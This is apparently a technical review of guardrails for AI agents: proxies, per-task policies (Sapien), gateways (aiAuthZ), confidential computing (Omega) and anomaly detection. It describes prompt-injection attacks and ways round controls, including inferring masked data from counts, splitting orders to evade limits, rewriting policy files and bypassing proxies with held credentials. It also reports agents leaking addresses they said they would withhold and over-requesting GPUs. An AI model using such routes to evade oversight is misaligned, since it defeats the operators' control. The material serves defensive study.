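Five tasks are far too few to show how often OBPE interferes with ordinary work. The researchers chose tasks to which the policy applied, but most of a real agent's calls might fall under no rule, like the test agent's usual order for four small machines. The 18-point drop is therefore a poor forecast for a company considering such a proxy. The experiment also didn't measure how much OBPE slows each call or how much of people's time the approvals would take.

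### What refusals, counts and errors give away

In the 1,065 trials with the full set of OBPE's controls, four answers contained an exact email address that OBPE had kept from the agent. OBPE had removed everything it was meant to, but the agents worked out the addresses from people's names, which they could see, and the company's address format, which they knew. In some cases they gave the address while explaining why they wouldn't disclose it. Redpanda tells customers that an agent never sees the unmasked value, which a reader could easily take to mean that the agent can't know it.

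In another trial, the leak came through row counts. OBPE masked the email field in each reply, but the agent could still filter searches by it. The agent asked how many records had an address containing certain text, and got two matches for "@partner" and one each for "yara" and "singh". The service compared the text with the real addresses before OBPE masked them, so each count revealed a little about those addresses. The automatic check recorded no failure because no exact address appeared in the answer.

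Database researchers have known about this problem for decades. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) illustrates it with a table of twelve university employees in which Dodd is the only female professor of computer science. Someone who knows this asks how many female computer science professors there are, and the answer is one. They then ask how many of those professors earn $15,000. The answer is again one, so they learn that Dodd earns $15,000.

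Refusing questions about very small groups isn't enough to keep individual records secret. The salaries of all five women in the table add up to $90,000, and those of the four who aren't computer science professors add up to $75,000. Neither question is about a single person, but subtracting the second total from the first gives Dodd's salary of $15,000. Denning and colleagues conclude that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics and still wouldn't keep its records secret.

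A refusal can also reveal information. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example with three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum and learns that it's 15, then asks for the largest. The system refuses because the answer would reveal one of the numbers. If the largest were 8, the answer wouldn't show which of the three it was, so the system would have no reason to refuse. It would refuse only if all three numbers were 5, which tells the user all of them.

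The system can avoid this by deciding whether to answer without looking at the secret values, using only the questions so far and the answers it has already given. The user could then have predicted any refusal, so they learn nothing from it. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) is based on this idea. The drawback is that the system has to refuse some harmless questions. For example, it would refuse to give the largest number even when that number was 8.

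Many proxy rules can refuse a request without revealing anyone's data. When a proxy refuses an order for more than four machines, the agent learns about the rule but nothing about anyone's data, since the agent chose the number itself. Rules that depend on stored facts can reveal those facts. For example, one of OBPE's sample policies holds changes to certain issues when those issues have the highest priority. An agent that isn't allowed to see an issue's priority could learn it from whether OBPE held the change.

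Error messages have the same effect. If a service replies "forbidden" to a request for a private file and "not found" for a file that doesn't exist, the difference confirms that the private file exists. To avoid this, GitHub answers "not found" when a request for a private resource isn't properly authenticated, according to its *Troubleshooting the REST API*. As a result, a developer who made a mistake with a credential may waste time looking for a missing repository. OBPE's designers face a similar choice with filtered lists. A warning that some records are missing reveals to the agent that protected data exists, but without the warning the agent may report a partial list as complete.

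The researchers suggest several defences against the leak through counts, though they tested none of them. A proxy could let the policy filter on a hidden field while stopping the agent from doing so. Banning such filters would be simpler, but it would disable legitimate rules that select records by a hidden field. A proxy could also round its counts or refuse to report on small groups, though the example of Dodd's salary shows that refusing to report on small groups is weak by itself. Limiting how many related questions an agent may ask would address the subtraction more directly, but the proxy would have to store earlier questions, and the version of OBPE in the experiment evaluated each call without them.

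## Sapien: rules that take earlier requests into account

The test agent's Cedar policy evaluates each order by itself, so the agent could get two hundred small machines by placing fifty permitted orders for four machines each. To prevent this, the proxy needs a stateful policy, whose decisions depend on earlier requests as well as the current one.

### A running total

The simplest stateful policy keeps a running total for each task. Let L be the largest number of machines the task may have, u the number already counted, and r the number in a new order. The proxy allows the order if

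u + r ≤ L

and then raises u to u + r. With L = 4, the test agent's usual order takes u from 0 to 4, and the proxy refuses any further order.

The check and the update have to happen in one step. Suppose a company runs two copies of its proxy with a shared record of u, and the agent sends two orders for four machines at once. Each copy reads u = 0, allows its order and writes u = 4. The agent now has eight machines while the record shows four, so later checks will use the wrong total. With enough copies, fifty simultaneous orders could again produce two hundred machines. A database can prevent this with an atomic operation, which nothing else can interrupt. The operation raises u only if the new value is within L, and otherwise reports a refusal.

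The proxy should also count the machines before it forwards the order, because another order could arrive while the provider is still working on the first. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies this to a whole session. The session has six ceilings, one of them on computing cost, and the system counts each action against the budget atomically before the action runs. If an agent passes part of the job to a sub-agent, everything the parent has already used counts against the sub-agent too. Muruaga proves that the possible damage can't grow from parent to sub-agent, but this doesn't limit the combined usage of two sub-agents with the same parent, so they need to share one counter.

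The purpose of the limit determines whether and when the total should fall. If the limit is on spending, the total should never fall, because stopping a machine doesn't refund the hours it has already run. If the limit is on machines running at once, the total should fall when the provider confirms that a machine has stopped. If it fell as soon as the agent asked to stop its machines, the agent could order four more while the old ones were still running. The proxy should also record each machine's identifier. Otherwise, it might subtract the same machine twice if the agent repeated its request.

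An order that times out is harder to count, because the provider may or may not have started the machines. Zhou and Zhang point out that releasing the reserved allowance risks exceeding the limit, while holding it indefinitely could block useful work. They suggest keeping the reservation until the provider reports what happened, and giving each operation an identifier that stays the same when the agent retries, so that the provider can recognise a duplicate. But if an agent responded to a timeout by replacing an order for four machines with two orders for two machines each, the identifiers would no longer match.

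Muruaga's system also checks the record of earlier requests against a list of forbidden combinations. For example, a company may allow an agent to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company, but not to do both in one session. A test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks, inserted the attacker's call directly into the agent's work. The system reduced data theft to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the type of task. In two settings, it also lowered the agents' usefulness, by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points.

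### A policy written for each task

Some rules can't be written until the user makes a request. If a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week, the agent needs to send money, but only to one person and in one amount, both of which it learns from the transaction history. If the user asks for a summary of their inbox, the agent shouldn't send money at all.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst that writes a new policy for each task. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's prompt and the tools' documentation and drafts a policy. It then checks the draft against a list of common mistakes and corrects any it finds. This model doesn't read emails, web pages or anything else the agent will find during the task, so hidden instructions there can't influence the initial policy.

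During the task, a program called the enforcer checks every tool call against the policy. If it refuses a call, it identifies the argument that failed and shows the agent the rule's code, so the agent can correct itself. The agent also sees the policy at the start, which helps it plan. Sapien doesn't send refusals to a person for review, though a company could add an approval step for risky actions after Sapien's check.

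A policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls, using notation from regular expressions, the compact patterns that Cedar leaves out. A full stop means "then", a plus sign means "or", and an asterisk means "any number of times". Two vertical bars let two parts of a task proceed side by side, with each part keeping its own order. The invented policy below is for the prompt "Run tonight's tests in Ireland on no more than four small machines, then shut them down".

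```
start_machines(machine_type="small",
               count=PREDICATE(at_most_four),
               region="eu-west-1")@order
. run_tests*
. stop_machines(ids=PREDICATE(from_this_order))

def at_most_four(n):
    return n <= 4

def from_this_order(ids):
    return set(ids) == set(order.result["ids"])
```

The agent must start with one order for up to four small machines in Ireland. The marker `@order` saves the call and the provider's reply. The agent can then run tests any number of times and stop the machines, but only the ones listed in the saved reply. `start_machines` appears once, without an asterisk, so the enforcer refuses a second order of any size.

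The enforcer's state consists of its position in the policy and the saved calls and replies. Sometimes a call fits more than one position. Suppose the user wants the agent to forward an invoice from a supplier called Acme and to answer a question from Bob, and both jobs start with an inbox search. When the agent searches for "Bob", the search fits both jobs, so the enforcer keeps both possibilities until a later call, such as forwarding the Acme invoice, fits only one.

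If a policy lets the agent repeat a call, Sapien saves the calls as a list, and a rule could in principle add up the machines requested in that list. But Sapien checks a call before it runs and records it only after the reply arrives. This works if the agent makes one call at a time. If the program running the agent sent two calls at once, both might pass before Sapien recorded either, as with the two copies of the proxy. To prevent this, the program would have to hold the second call until the first had finished.

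Sapien also can't ensure that an agent makes necessary calls, as Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge; it can only block unauthorised ones. It accepts any sequence of calls that could be the start of a permitted one, so the agent could order four machines and never stop them. A separate timer could shut the machines down.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Sometimes the prompt doesn't say what the agent will have to do. If a user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list" and gives a web address, the first policy can permit only fetching the page. Sapien leaves a gap in the policy after that step. When the page arrives, Sapien sends the page's text to the policy-writing model, which fills the gap with rules for the tasks on the list.

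Other rules need a judgement about meaning, such as whether an email is a fair summary of a document. For these, a policy can send a yes-or-no question to a language model, along with only the texts it has to compare. Hidden instructions in the document might make this model give a wrong answer, but the rest of the policy would still apply. If the policy fixes the recipient as Alice, the attacker may be able to change the email's text but can't send it to someone else.

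### Attacks and completed tasks

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and on the 108 tasks of Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents work for dozens of steps with more than 600 tools. They compared it with agents that had no policy and with agents that had a model-written list of permitted tools for each task. They used two Gemini and two Claude models, but ran three of them on only 20 Toolathlon tasks because of the cost.

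To test security, the researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that the attacker could fool every model that read untrusted text, including the one that filled gaps in a policy. They checked whether the policy banned a tool the attack needed, replayed known attacks, and had another model search for an allowed sequence that would work. People decided the remaining cases.

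| Result | No policy | List of tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks ruled out, AgentDojo (four models) | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Attacks ruled out, all Toolathlon tasks (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Average time per task, AgentDojo (four models) | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
| Average time per task, all Toolathlon tasks (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

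The Toolathlon result is more relevant to the order of sixteen machines, because the Toolathlon attacks misuse tools that the task needs, just as the test agent needs `start_machines`. Sapien ruled out about twice as many of these attacks as the list of tools did, but roughly a third remained possible. The benchmark includes no attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote their own.

On each benchmark, more than four-fifths of the successful attacks differed from correct behavior in the meaning of some text, such as the contents of a file the agent was supposed to write. A request for machines includes a type and a number that a program can check, so it should be easier to control than the actions in most of these attacks.

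Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with Sapien than with no policy. On AgentDojo, they completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks, depending on the model. In the 80 runs on the smaller set of Toolathlon tasks, they completed 43 tasks, compared with 45 without a policy. Some failures occurred because the model that wrote the policy guessed wrong about data it hadn't seen. For example, one policy required "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the prompt, but the database had "London Luxury".

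Feedback on refusals helped much more in the longer tasks of Toolathlon, where agents resolved 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, agents made an allowed call after only 17 of 54 refusals. The call refused on AgentDojo was usually the main action of the task, such as changing a payment, and the agent had no other way to do it.

Most of the extra time went into writing the policy, which took an average of 148 seconds on the full set of Toolathlon tasks. Checks that didn't call a model took less than a millisecond. A delay of two and a half minutes would hardly matter for a nightly test run, but it could annoy someone who wants a quick answer to an email.

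### Whether the policy matches the user's intention

Sapien depends on a trustworthy prompt. Tiffany and colleagues keep untrusted text away from the policy-writing model because it may not be able to resist hidden instructions. This is simple when a user types the request, but a scheduled program might start the test agent with a prompt that includes a developer's description of the latest code change. If outsiders can submit changes, an attacker could use the description to ask for sixteen GPU machines, and the policy might allow them.

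Attackers could also exploit the tools' documentation. Sapien assumes that tools behave as documented, and its policy-writing model reads the documentation. A malicious developer who hid instructions in a tool's description could influence both the agent and the policy meant to control it.

The gaps in a policy also let untrusted text back in. Tiffany and colleagues argue that a user who tells an agent to follow a TODO list has made the list part of the request. That is reasonable for a private list, but if other people can edit it, an attacker can add a task and the new rules will permit it. The security test counted every such gap as a success for the attacker if the attacker could influence the text, which is fair.

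Even an honest developer may leave the limit out of the prompt. The example prompt mentions four small machines, but a developer would more likely write "Run tonight's tests". The policy-writing model would then have to estimate how many machines the tests require, and Sapien permits every reasonable reading of a vague prompt. The limit of four is company policy, so it fits better in a hand-written rule in a gateway like Amazon's. Sapien could then narrow the agent's access further for each task.

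The model can also write a looser policy than the prompt justifies. Loose policies accounted for 16% of the successful attacks on Toolathlon, often because a policy restricted the agent to a folder instead of the one file it needed. In one AgentDojo policy, the model got an argument's name wrong, which left the real argument without any limit. Checking the policy against the tool's schema, as Amazon's gateway does, would have caught that mistake. Nobody has to write or review Sapien's policies, which makes it practical to create a new one for every task but also means that nobody may notice a loose one.

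### Order of events and paths of information

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's history to enforce the instructions in "skills", packages of guidance and code that teach agents particular jobs. A skill might tell the agent to validate a file before using it. VIGIL records each tool call with its arguments and result. Before the next call runs, a logic solver checks whether the call would break a rule about the order of events. The rule can require both steps to involve the same value, so that validating one file doesn't count as validating another.

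Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs. It caught 69 of the 72 that broke a rule and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 that didn't. A language model that read the whole record of each run caught 48 and wrongly flagged 5. VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per run, nearly all of it for a model to translate the skill's instructions into rules. Some false alarms came from that translation, as when the model turned a rule about bulk calendar changes into a rule about every change. The researchers left out runs in which it was unclear whether the agent broke a rule, so the error rates could be higher in ordinary use.

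They also ran VIGIL on published skills and found a case similar to the test agent's. An NVIDIA skill didn't limit how often an agent could resubmit a job to Slurm, a program that allocates a computer cluster's resources, and the agent kept requesting GPUs after its evaluations failed. The researchers had replaced the outside commands with stand-ins, so the requests never reached a real cluster, but NVIDIA acknowledged that the cost was a real concern. VIGIL's language can limit the number of orders, but it can't add up the machines in them.

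*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that tracks where information travels. SEAgent draws a graph of users, agents, tools and databases, with an arrow wherever one passes information to another. Administrators label each tool, for example as a source of unchecked outside text or as able to take sensitive actions. Under one rule, SEAgent refuses a sensitive action if a path leads to it from unchecked outside text, even through several agents. In one scenario, a web-browsing agent with malicious instructions asks a trusted agent to unlock the front door. SEAgent blocks the call because the path starts with an unverified agent.

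This would block an order for sixteen machines if the test agent had read a malicious web page first. But it would also block the usual order for four, since the path is identical. If the agent had read nothing from outside, the rule wouldn't apply to either order. SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, whereas Sapien refuses any call that its policy doesn't permit.

SEAgent stopped every attack in its AgentDojo tests, but this result isn't directly comparable with Sapien's 93% to 95% because the tests were different. Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent by running planted attacks against a working agent, which resisted many of them even without protection. Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that the attacker already controlled the agent and counting any route the policy left open. SEAgent's result also depends on correct labels, which the system can't update while agents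 are working. Its two false alarms in a separate test of ordinary tasks came from labelling Wikipedia as unchecked text.

### Requests that never enter the record

A history-based rule can use only what its monitor records. One of VIGIL's three misses involved a script that was supposed to archive a file securely. The script created an unencrypted archive, skipped a required check, and then deleted the original. VIGIL recorded only that the agent had run the script. If the test agent's `run_tests` tool ran a script that ordered machines directly from the provider, Sapien would likewise count a test run and no machines.

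The record of earlier requests also has to last long enough. Each Sapien policy covers one task, so fifty tasks that each order four machines could still produce two hundred machines. SEAgent clears its graph after the agent finishes each user request, and restores only the history that a language model selects as relevant. Muruaga's threat model excludes attackers who act across several sessions. Statistical detection of unusual sequences might reveal a pattern over a longer period, but it also needs records that cover the whole period.

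Other agents cause the same difficulty. SEAgent can follow a request from one agent to another if both are in its graph. If the test agent emailed a colleague's agent at another company and asked it to order machines, the graph would show the email but nothing after it. Machines that the test agent starts could also order more machines if they hold a credential that allows it.

An account quota like Amazon's would cover orders from tools, scripts and new machines, but an order placed through a second account would count against a separate quota.

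## aiAuthZ and Omega: keeping the rules and credentials out of the agent's reach

The rules so far work only if the agent can't change or avoid them. Suppose the test agent's proxy reads its rules from a file on the machine where the agent runs. An agent that can write files could change `count <= 4` to `count <= 400`, and the proxy would enforce the new number. If the agent holds an Amazon credential, it can bypass the proxy and order machines with a script.

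Two research systems keep the rules and credentials out of the agent's reach. aiAuthZ moves them to another machine, while Omega keeps the agent and the check on one machine and uses processor features to separate them.

### Credentials the agent never holds

Agents often hold far more credentials than they need. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, notes that many development frameworks guide people to store keys as unencrypted environment variables, which programs started by the agent can usually read. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, describes an audit that found keys in shell start-up files, in project folders, and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read.

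Its remedy is a sidecar, a small proxy that runs in its own container next to each agent. Like Nous Research's proxy, it holds the real keys and adds them to outgoing requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send any request the sidecar's rules permit.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports 16 checks on a similar arrangement, all of which gave the expected result. A program in the sandbox made a successful authenticated request to GitHub without holding a credential. A search of its 20 environment variables and 12 common storage locations found no secrets, although it can't rule out secrets stored elsewhere.

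### One request through aiAuthZ

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an open-source gateway that runs on a host the agent has no credentials for. The host stores the policies, the users' signing keys and the secrets for outside services. The design also addresses agents' inability to tell who wrote the text they read, a problem the earlier gateways mostly leave to the login system. For example, anyone in a shared chat channel can write that the owner has approved something.

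Suppose a developer asks the test agent to run the tests. Her software signs the message with a secret key k, which only she and the gateway hold:

signature = HMAC(k; user, session, H(message), nonce, time)

HMAC is a standard function that combines a secret key with a hash. H(message) is the message's hash, and the nonce is a random value that works only once. The gateway recalculates the signature with its own copy of k. It rejects the message if the signatures differ, if the time falls outside a set window (300 seconds by default), or if the nonce has appeared before. Someone who captures the message therefore can't send it again.

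The gateway then ties the session to the developer, and every tool call must include the identifier of her latest verified message. The identifier expires after a set period. For a nightly run with no developer awake, a scheduling program could sign the message under the "system" role. The other three roles that aiAuthZ recognises are owner, member and guest.

When the agent calls `start_machines`, the gateway applies three checks in order:

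1. The role check looks up whether the user's role may use this tool. The supplied configuration refuses any tool that the policy doesn't list.
2. The argument check applies limits on file paths, web addresses, message recipients and the size of anything the tool writes.
3. The rate check counts permitted calls to each tool over a fixed period. It leaves out refused calls, so an attacker can't use up the allowance with requests that fail.

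The order for sixteen machines could pass all three. The agent's role has to permit `start_machines`, the argument limits that Kodathala describes don't cover quantities, and one order counts as one call however many machines it includes. An operator would have to add a limit on the number of machines, which aiAuthZ would then keep where the agent couldn't edit it.

By default, the gateway only returns a verdict, and the agent's own software makes the approved call. That software needs a credential, and an attacker who controls it can ignore a refusal. In NIST's terms, only the decision point has moved to a safe place, because the agent's software still does the enforcing. If the operator turns on forwarding mode, the agent refers to a secret by name, and the gateway fills in the real one and sends the call itself. The test agent needs forwarding mode so that a script that contacts Amazon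 directly has no key to sign its order with.

When Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in shell, file and web tools still switched on, the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway. aiAuthZ therefore includes a program that scans an agent's settings for overlapping tools, and a network configuration that lets traffic out only through the gateway. The operator has to use both, because the gateway can't impose either.

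### What the aiAuthZ tests measured

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attacks adapted from Agents of Chaos, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents. He ran each attack five times per model and counted an attack as attempted if the model made the dangerous call even once. The 14 models that completed testing on all eight attacks refused between 38% and 100% of them. The most expensive model, Opus 4.8, refused half.

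When the gateway treated the caller as someone other than the owner, no dangerous calls got through. Kodathala acknowledges that a policy forbidding a tool will obviously block it. The result is still useful because the outcome no longer depends on which model the company chose.

A second comparison measures the effect of signed messages. On nine attacks from the same study, the full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked only arguments blocked four. In the five it missed, an attacker posed as the owner and requested an action the owner was allowed to take. A proxy that can't identify the requester must either allow the action for everyone or refuse it to everyone, including the owner. Kodathala wrote the reduced version himself to imitate a rival design, so the comparison doesn't measure the rival product.

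Checking identity doesn't help when hidden instructions reach an agent working for its rightful user, which is the situation the banking tasks in AgentDojo test. aiAuthZ used a list of approved payees to block seven calls that would have served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. The same list blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new, and when there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. Both models had already resisted all 20 attacks without any defence, so the gateway did more harm than good on this benchmark.

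The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to make each decision. This time includes only the gateway's own work, so the network trip to a separate host would presumably add to it.

### A log that reveals tampering

aiAuthZ records every decision in a hash chain. If rᵢ is the content of row i, the row's hash is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, rᵢ)

Each hash depends on the one before it, so someone who changes row 40 to hide a refused order would have to recalculate that row's hash and every later one to make the chain match again. The hashes cover a digest of any personal data, not the encrypted data itself, so the operator can erase that data when the law requires it without breaking the chain.

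However, someone who controls the whole database can recalculate every hash and produce a false chain that passes every check. To catch this, the operator has to keep copies of the latest hash somewhere else. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, does this at intervals. The longer the interval, the more recent history could disappear without immediate detection, so the paper suggests that high-risk systems store a copy after every privileged action.

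The copies also need to be outside the operator's control for outsiders to rely on them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an auditor who reads a log kept entirely on the operator's systems still has to trust the operator. aiAuthZ's signatures require the same trust, because the gateway holds a copy of the developer's key and its operator could use it to forge a message from her. Public-key signatures would fix this, because only the developer would hold the signing key, but they are slower and the keys take more work to manage.

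A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a similar logging system, explicitly doesn't aim to guarantee a complete record. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that checking for gaps requires a second record that the agent doesn't write. In their invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that an email to a press address was confirmed in the agent's own chat window. The mail gateway's log shows that the email was delivered, but the server that issues approvals has no approval covering it, so the firm's claim is false.

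The test agent's owner could likewise compare the gateway's log with Amazon's record of machines started. A machine that appears only in Amazon's record came from an order that bypassed the gateway.

### Omega: protection from the host's operator

aiAuthZ assumes that its host is trustworthy. If a company rents that host from a cloud provider, an intruder in the provider's systems might be able to read the gateway's memory, with all the keys in it. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, present Omega, a system designed to work even if an attacker controls the provider's software.

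Omega runs inside a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others, and the cloud provider's software can normally read its memory. In a confidential one, the processor encrypts the memory to prevent this. Omega uses AMD processors with this feature and NVIDIA H100 GPUs with a similar one, so the language model is protected too.

Giving each agent its own confidential machine would be slow, since one takes about 18 seconds to start. Omega instead runs many agents in one machine, which it divides into three privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level and controls the other levels' access to memory. The middle level contains the policy check and everything that communicates with the outside. The agents run at the lowest level, with no direct access to the network or storage. They must request each tool call through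 the middle level, and they can't read or change the policy there.

A user can check all this through remote attestation, which *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes as proof that a program is running as expected and unmodified. The hardware hashes the monitor before it starts, and the system then hashes each component as it loads. The user sends a random number, and the processor returns a signed report containing that number and evidence of what it started. The random number shows that the report is new. The user compares the hashes with the published ones and sets up an encrypted connection before sending any data.

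After each task, Omega returns a second report that covers the user's input, the policy and the result. To save time, it reuses earlier measurements of anything that hasn't changed. Checking the platform took 8.3 seconds and checking the model took 15.6 seconds, but a new input and result took about 0.2 seconds. Bodea and colleagues used automated proof software to verify that when a user accepts the report, the result came from a genuine Omega system, provided the hardware's own reports are correct.

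Attestation identifies the software and the policy but doesn't show whether either is any good. A policy that allowed sixteen GPU machines would pass as easily as one that allowed four small ones. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, notes that the evidence is useful only to the extent that the recipient can interpret it, and that the protected boundary doesn't include outside tools. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a different kind of attestation, which would certify whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it was authorised to do.

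### Omega's policy results

Omega's rules can compare arguments and count calls. The invented rule below would permit one order for up to four machines. It would block both the order for sixteen and the series of fifty small orders.

```
p :- functionIs("start_machines")
     ∧ le(argVal("count"), 4)
     ∧ le(numCalls("start_machines"), 1)
```

Bodea and colleagues tested such rules on five kinds of attack, with 20 user prompts for each. In the repeated-call test, a user asks for a guitar, and hidden text tells the agent that guitars must be bought in pairs. The table gives average success rates over ten runs with OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B.

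| Attack | Success without a policy | Success with Omega's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sending private data out | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeating a permitted action | 90% | 0% |
| Opening a forbidden file | 100% | 0% |
| Using a privileged tool | 99.5% | 0% |
| Changing the task, such as the amount of a payment | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

As in the Redpanda experiment, the researchers wrote both the attacks and the policies meant to stop them. The tools were stand-ins that only reported what the agent had asked for. The last zero also depends on the user, because Omega prompts them to confirm the payment and the attack would succeed if they approved it without checking the amount.

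Blocking an attack didn't always get the user's task done. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal use, but only 71.2% after the attacker's text entered its context. Turning the policy on raised this to 81%. Omega returns an error when it refuses a call, which sometimes led the model to make the correct one.

A more serious gap is that the prototype didn't yet have the three privilege levels when Bodea and colleagues evaluated it. They also ran the evaluation without the checks on software as it loads. The results therefore show that the rules matched the attacks, but not whether an agent could break into the middle level and rewrite the rules. The design also excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are ways of inferring secrets from things like timing.

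Each policy check took 39.8 milliseconds, or about 2.4% of the roughly 1.67 seconds that the model needed for a request. But in a test of the complete system on realistic web tasks, each step took 36% longer on average than with ordinary containers, partly because the GPU's protection slows the model down.

### Whom each design requires people to trust

| Party | aiAuthZ | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the host | Could read the keys and change the rules | Can't read or change them if the hardware works, but can switch the system off |
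| Hardware maker | No special role | AMD and NVIDIA vouch for what is running |
| Policy author | A mistake in the policy takes effect | A mistake in the policy takes effect |
| User | Must keep the signing key secret | Must check the reports and, for some actions, confirm them |

Omega's extra protection may not be worth much for the test agent. The company already relies on Amazon to start the right machines and bill for them correctly, so it gains little by hiding the agent's policy from Amazon. A bank whose agents read customer records on rented computers has a much better reason to want that protection.

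### The proxy as a target

A gateway that holds every credential is also an attractive target for attackers. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that connects applications to many companies' language models, had three serious security incidents in 2026.

On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the versions were available for about 40 minutes, while Kodathala cites a report that they were available for three hours and downloaded some 47,000 times. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) then announced a rebuilt release process with stronger safeguards.

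In April, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in the code that checks callers' keys. The code inserted the caller's key directly into a database query, so an attacker with no account could send a "key" containing database commands. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), the official record of the flaw, this could expose the credentials that the proxy manages. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026) reported that attackers were using the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure.

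On 21 October, an attacker got through the release process again and published a version that stole credentials and installed tools for running code remotely. In *Contained*, Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) say that the attacker had to defeat several independent controls and that all earlier versions were safe.

These incidents make it hard to give simple advice about updates. Companies that installed new versions immediately were most exposed in March and October, while those that waited were most exposed in April.

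*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that uses short-lived credentials for application traffic. Each credential covers a single application, so a stolen copy gives limited access and soon stops working. But an attacker who stays inside the gateway can keep requesting new ones, and the October malware included tools for staying there. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping keys in hardware so that nobody can copy them, with a separate key for each service. An intruder might still be able to use the keys in place.

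Separate gateways reduce the damage from each break-in. If the test agent has its own gateway, whose only credential can start small machines in Ireland, an intruder who breaks into that gateway gets nothing from the finance department. In *Caging the Agents*, each agent has its own sidecar, but each sidecar holds keys for several services, so a break-in at one would expose all the keys it holds.

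Running several copies of the same gateway, as Rig Research would, protects against failures but not break-ins. Kodathala warns that the copies must share their record of nonces, or an attacker could reuse a captured message at each copy. The shared store becomes another component that can stop every agent if it fails.

Independent logs help after a break-in, when the intruder may have written false entries in the gateway's own log. Amazon's record would still show the order for sixteen machines, unless the stolen credential also let the intruder delete that record.

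## Google's Agent Anomaly Detection: finding requests that are allowed but unusual

Amazon's gateway blocked the order for sixteen machines because an administrator had set a limit of four. Without that limit, the order would have broken no rule and would have appeared in the logs as an ordinary, successful request. It would still have been an anomaly, because the test agent had never ordered anything like it. Software can look for such departures from an agent's baseline without anyone describing them in advance.

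Google announced Agent Anomaly Detection, a service of this kind, at its Cloud Next conference in April 2026. It combines statistical models with a language model that acts as a judge, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*.

### From an agent's logs to a finding

Agent Anomaly Detection works outside the request path. While an agent runs, its software records prompts, replies and tool calls in OpenTelemetry format, and the service analyzes those records afterwards. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers of analysis. The first uses lightweight statistical and machine-learning models to pick out unusual sessions. The second applies slower reasoning to each of those sessions and produces a verdict with a plain-language explanation. The third examines individual tool calls and their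 arguments.

Judging every session with a language model would be expensive, so the first layer selects which sessions reach the judge. Suppose the test agent runs on Google's platform and orders its machines from Amazon as before. On the unusual night, its session has the usual number of tool calls and about the usual amount of text. A first layer that measured only those two quantities would not flag the session, but one that also read the number of machines from the call's arguments would. Google Cloud doesn't specify which quantities its models measure or how far back the measurements go.

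The service looks for misuse of tools, abuse of identity or privileges, failures that spread between agents, "rogue" agents that abandon their assigned role, and resource exhaustion. Resource exhaustion covers intentional or runaway overuse of computing power, language-model tokens or network bandwidth, so an order for 128 unneeded GPUs would count.

Google Cloud describes the service as "near real-time" without giving a figure in minutes, although Infosecurity Magazine reported that it works in real time. The results appear as findings in Security Command Center, Google's central service for reporting threats, which Google Cloud's *View security and audit findings* also describes. The overview mentions no way to block a request. Amazon may well have started the sixteen machines by the time a finding appears, and somebody then has to read the finding and shut the machines down.

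The service only covers agents that run on Google's Agent Runtime, use the Python version of Google's development kit and keep their logs in the United States. Customers have to request access and switch the analysis on for each agent. The logs must also include the contents of prompts and replies, which is more than a proxy can safely record, according to OpenClaw's documentation. A company that uses the service therefore has to protect a stored record of what its agents read and write.

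Unregistered agents leave no such logs. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, warns security managers that if they refuse to approve agents, employees will connect them anyway, with no telemetry.

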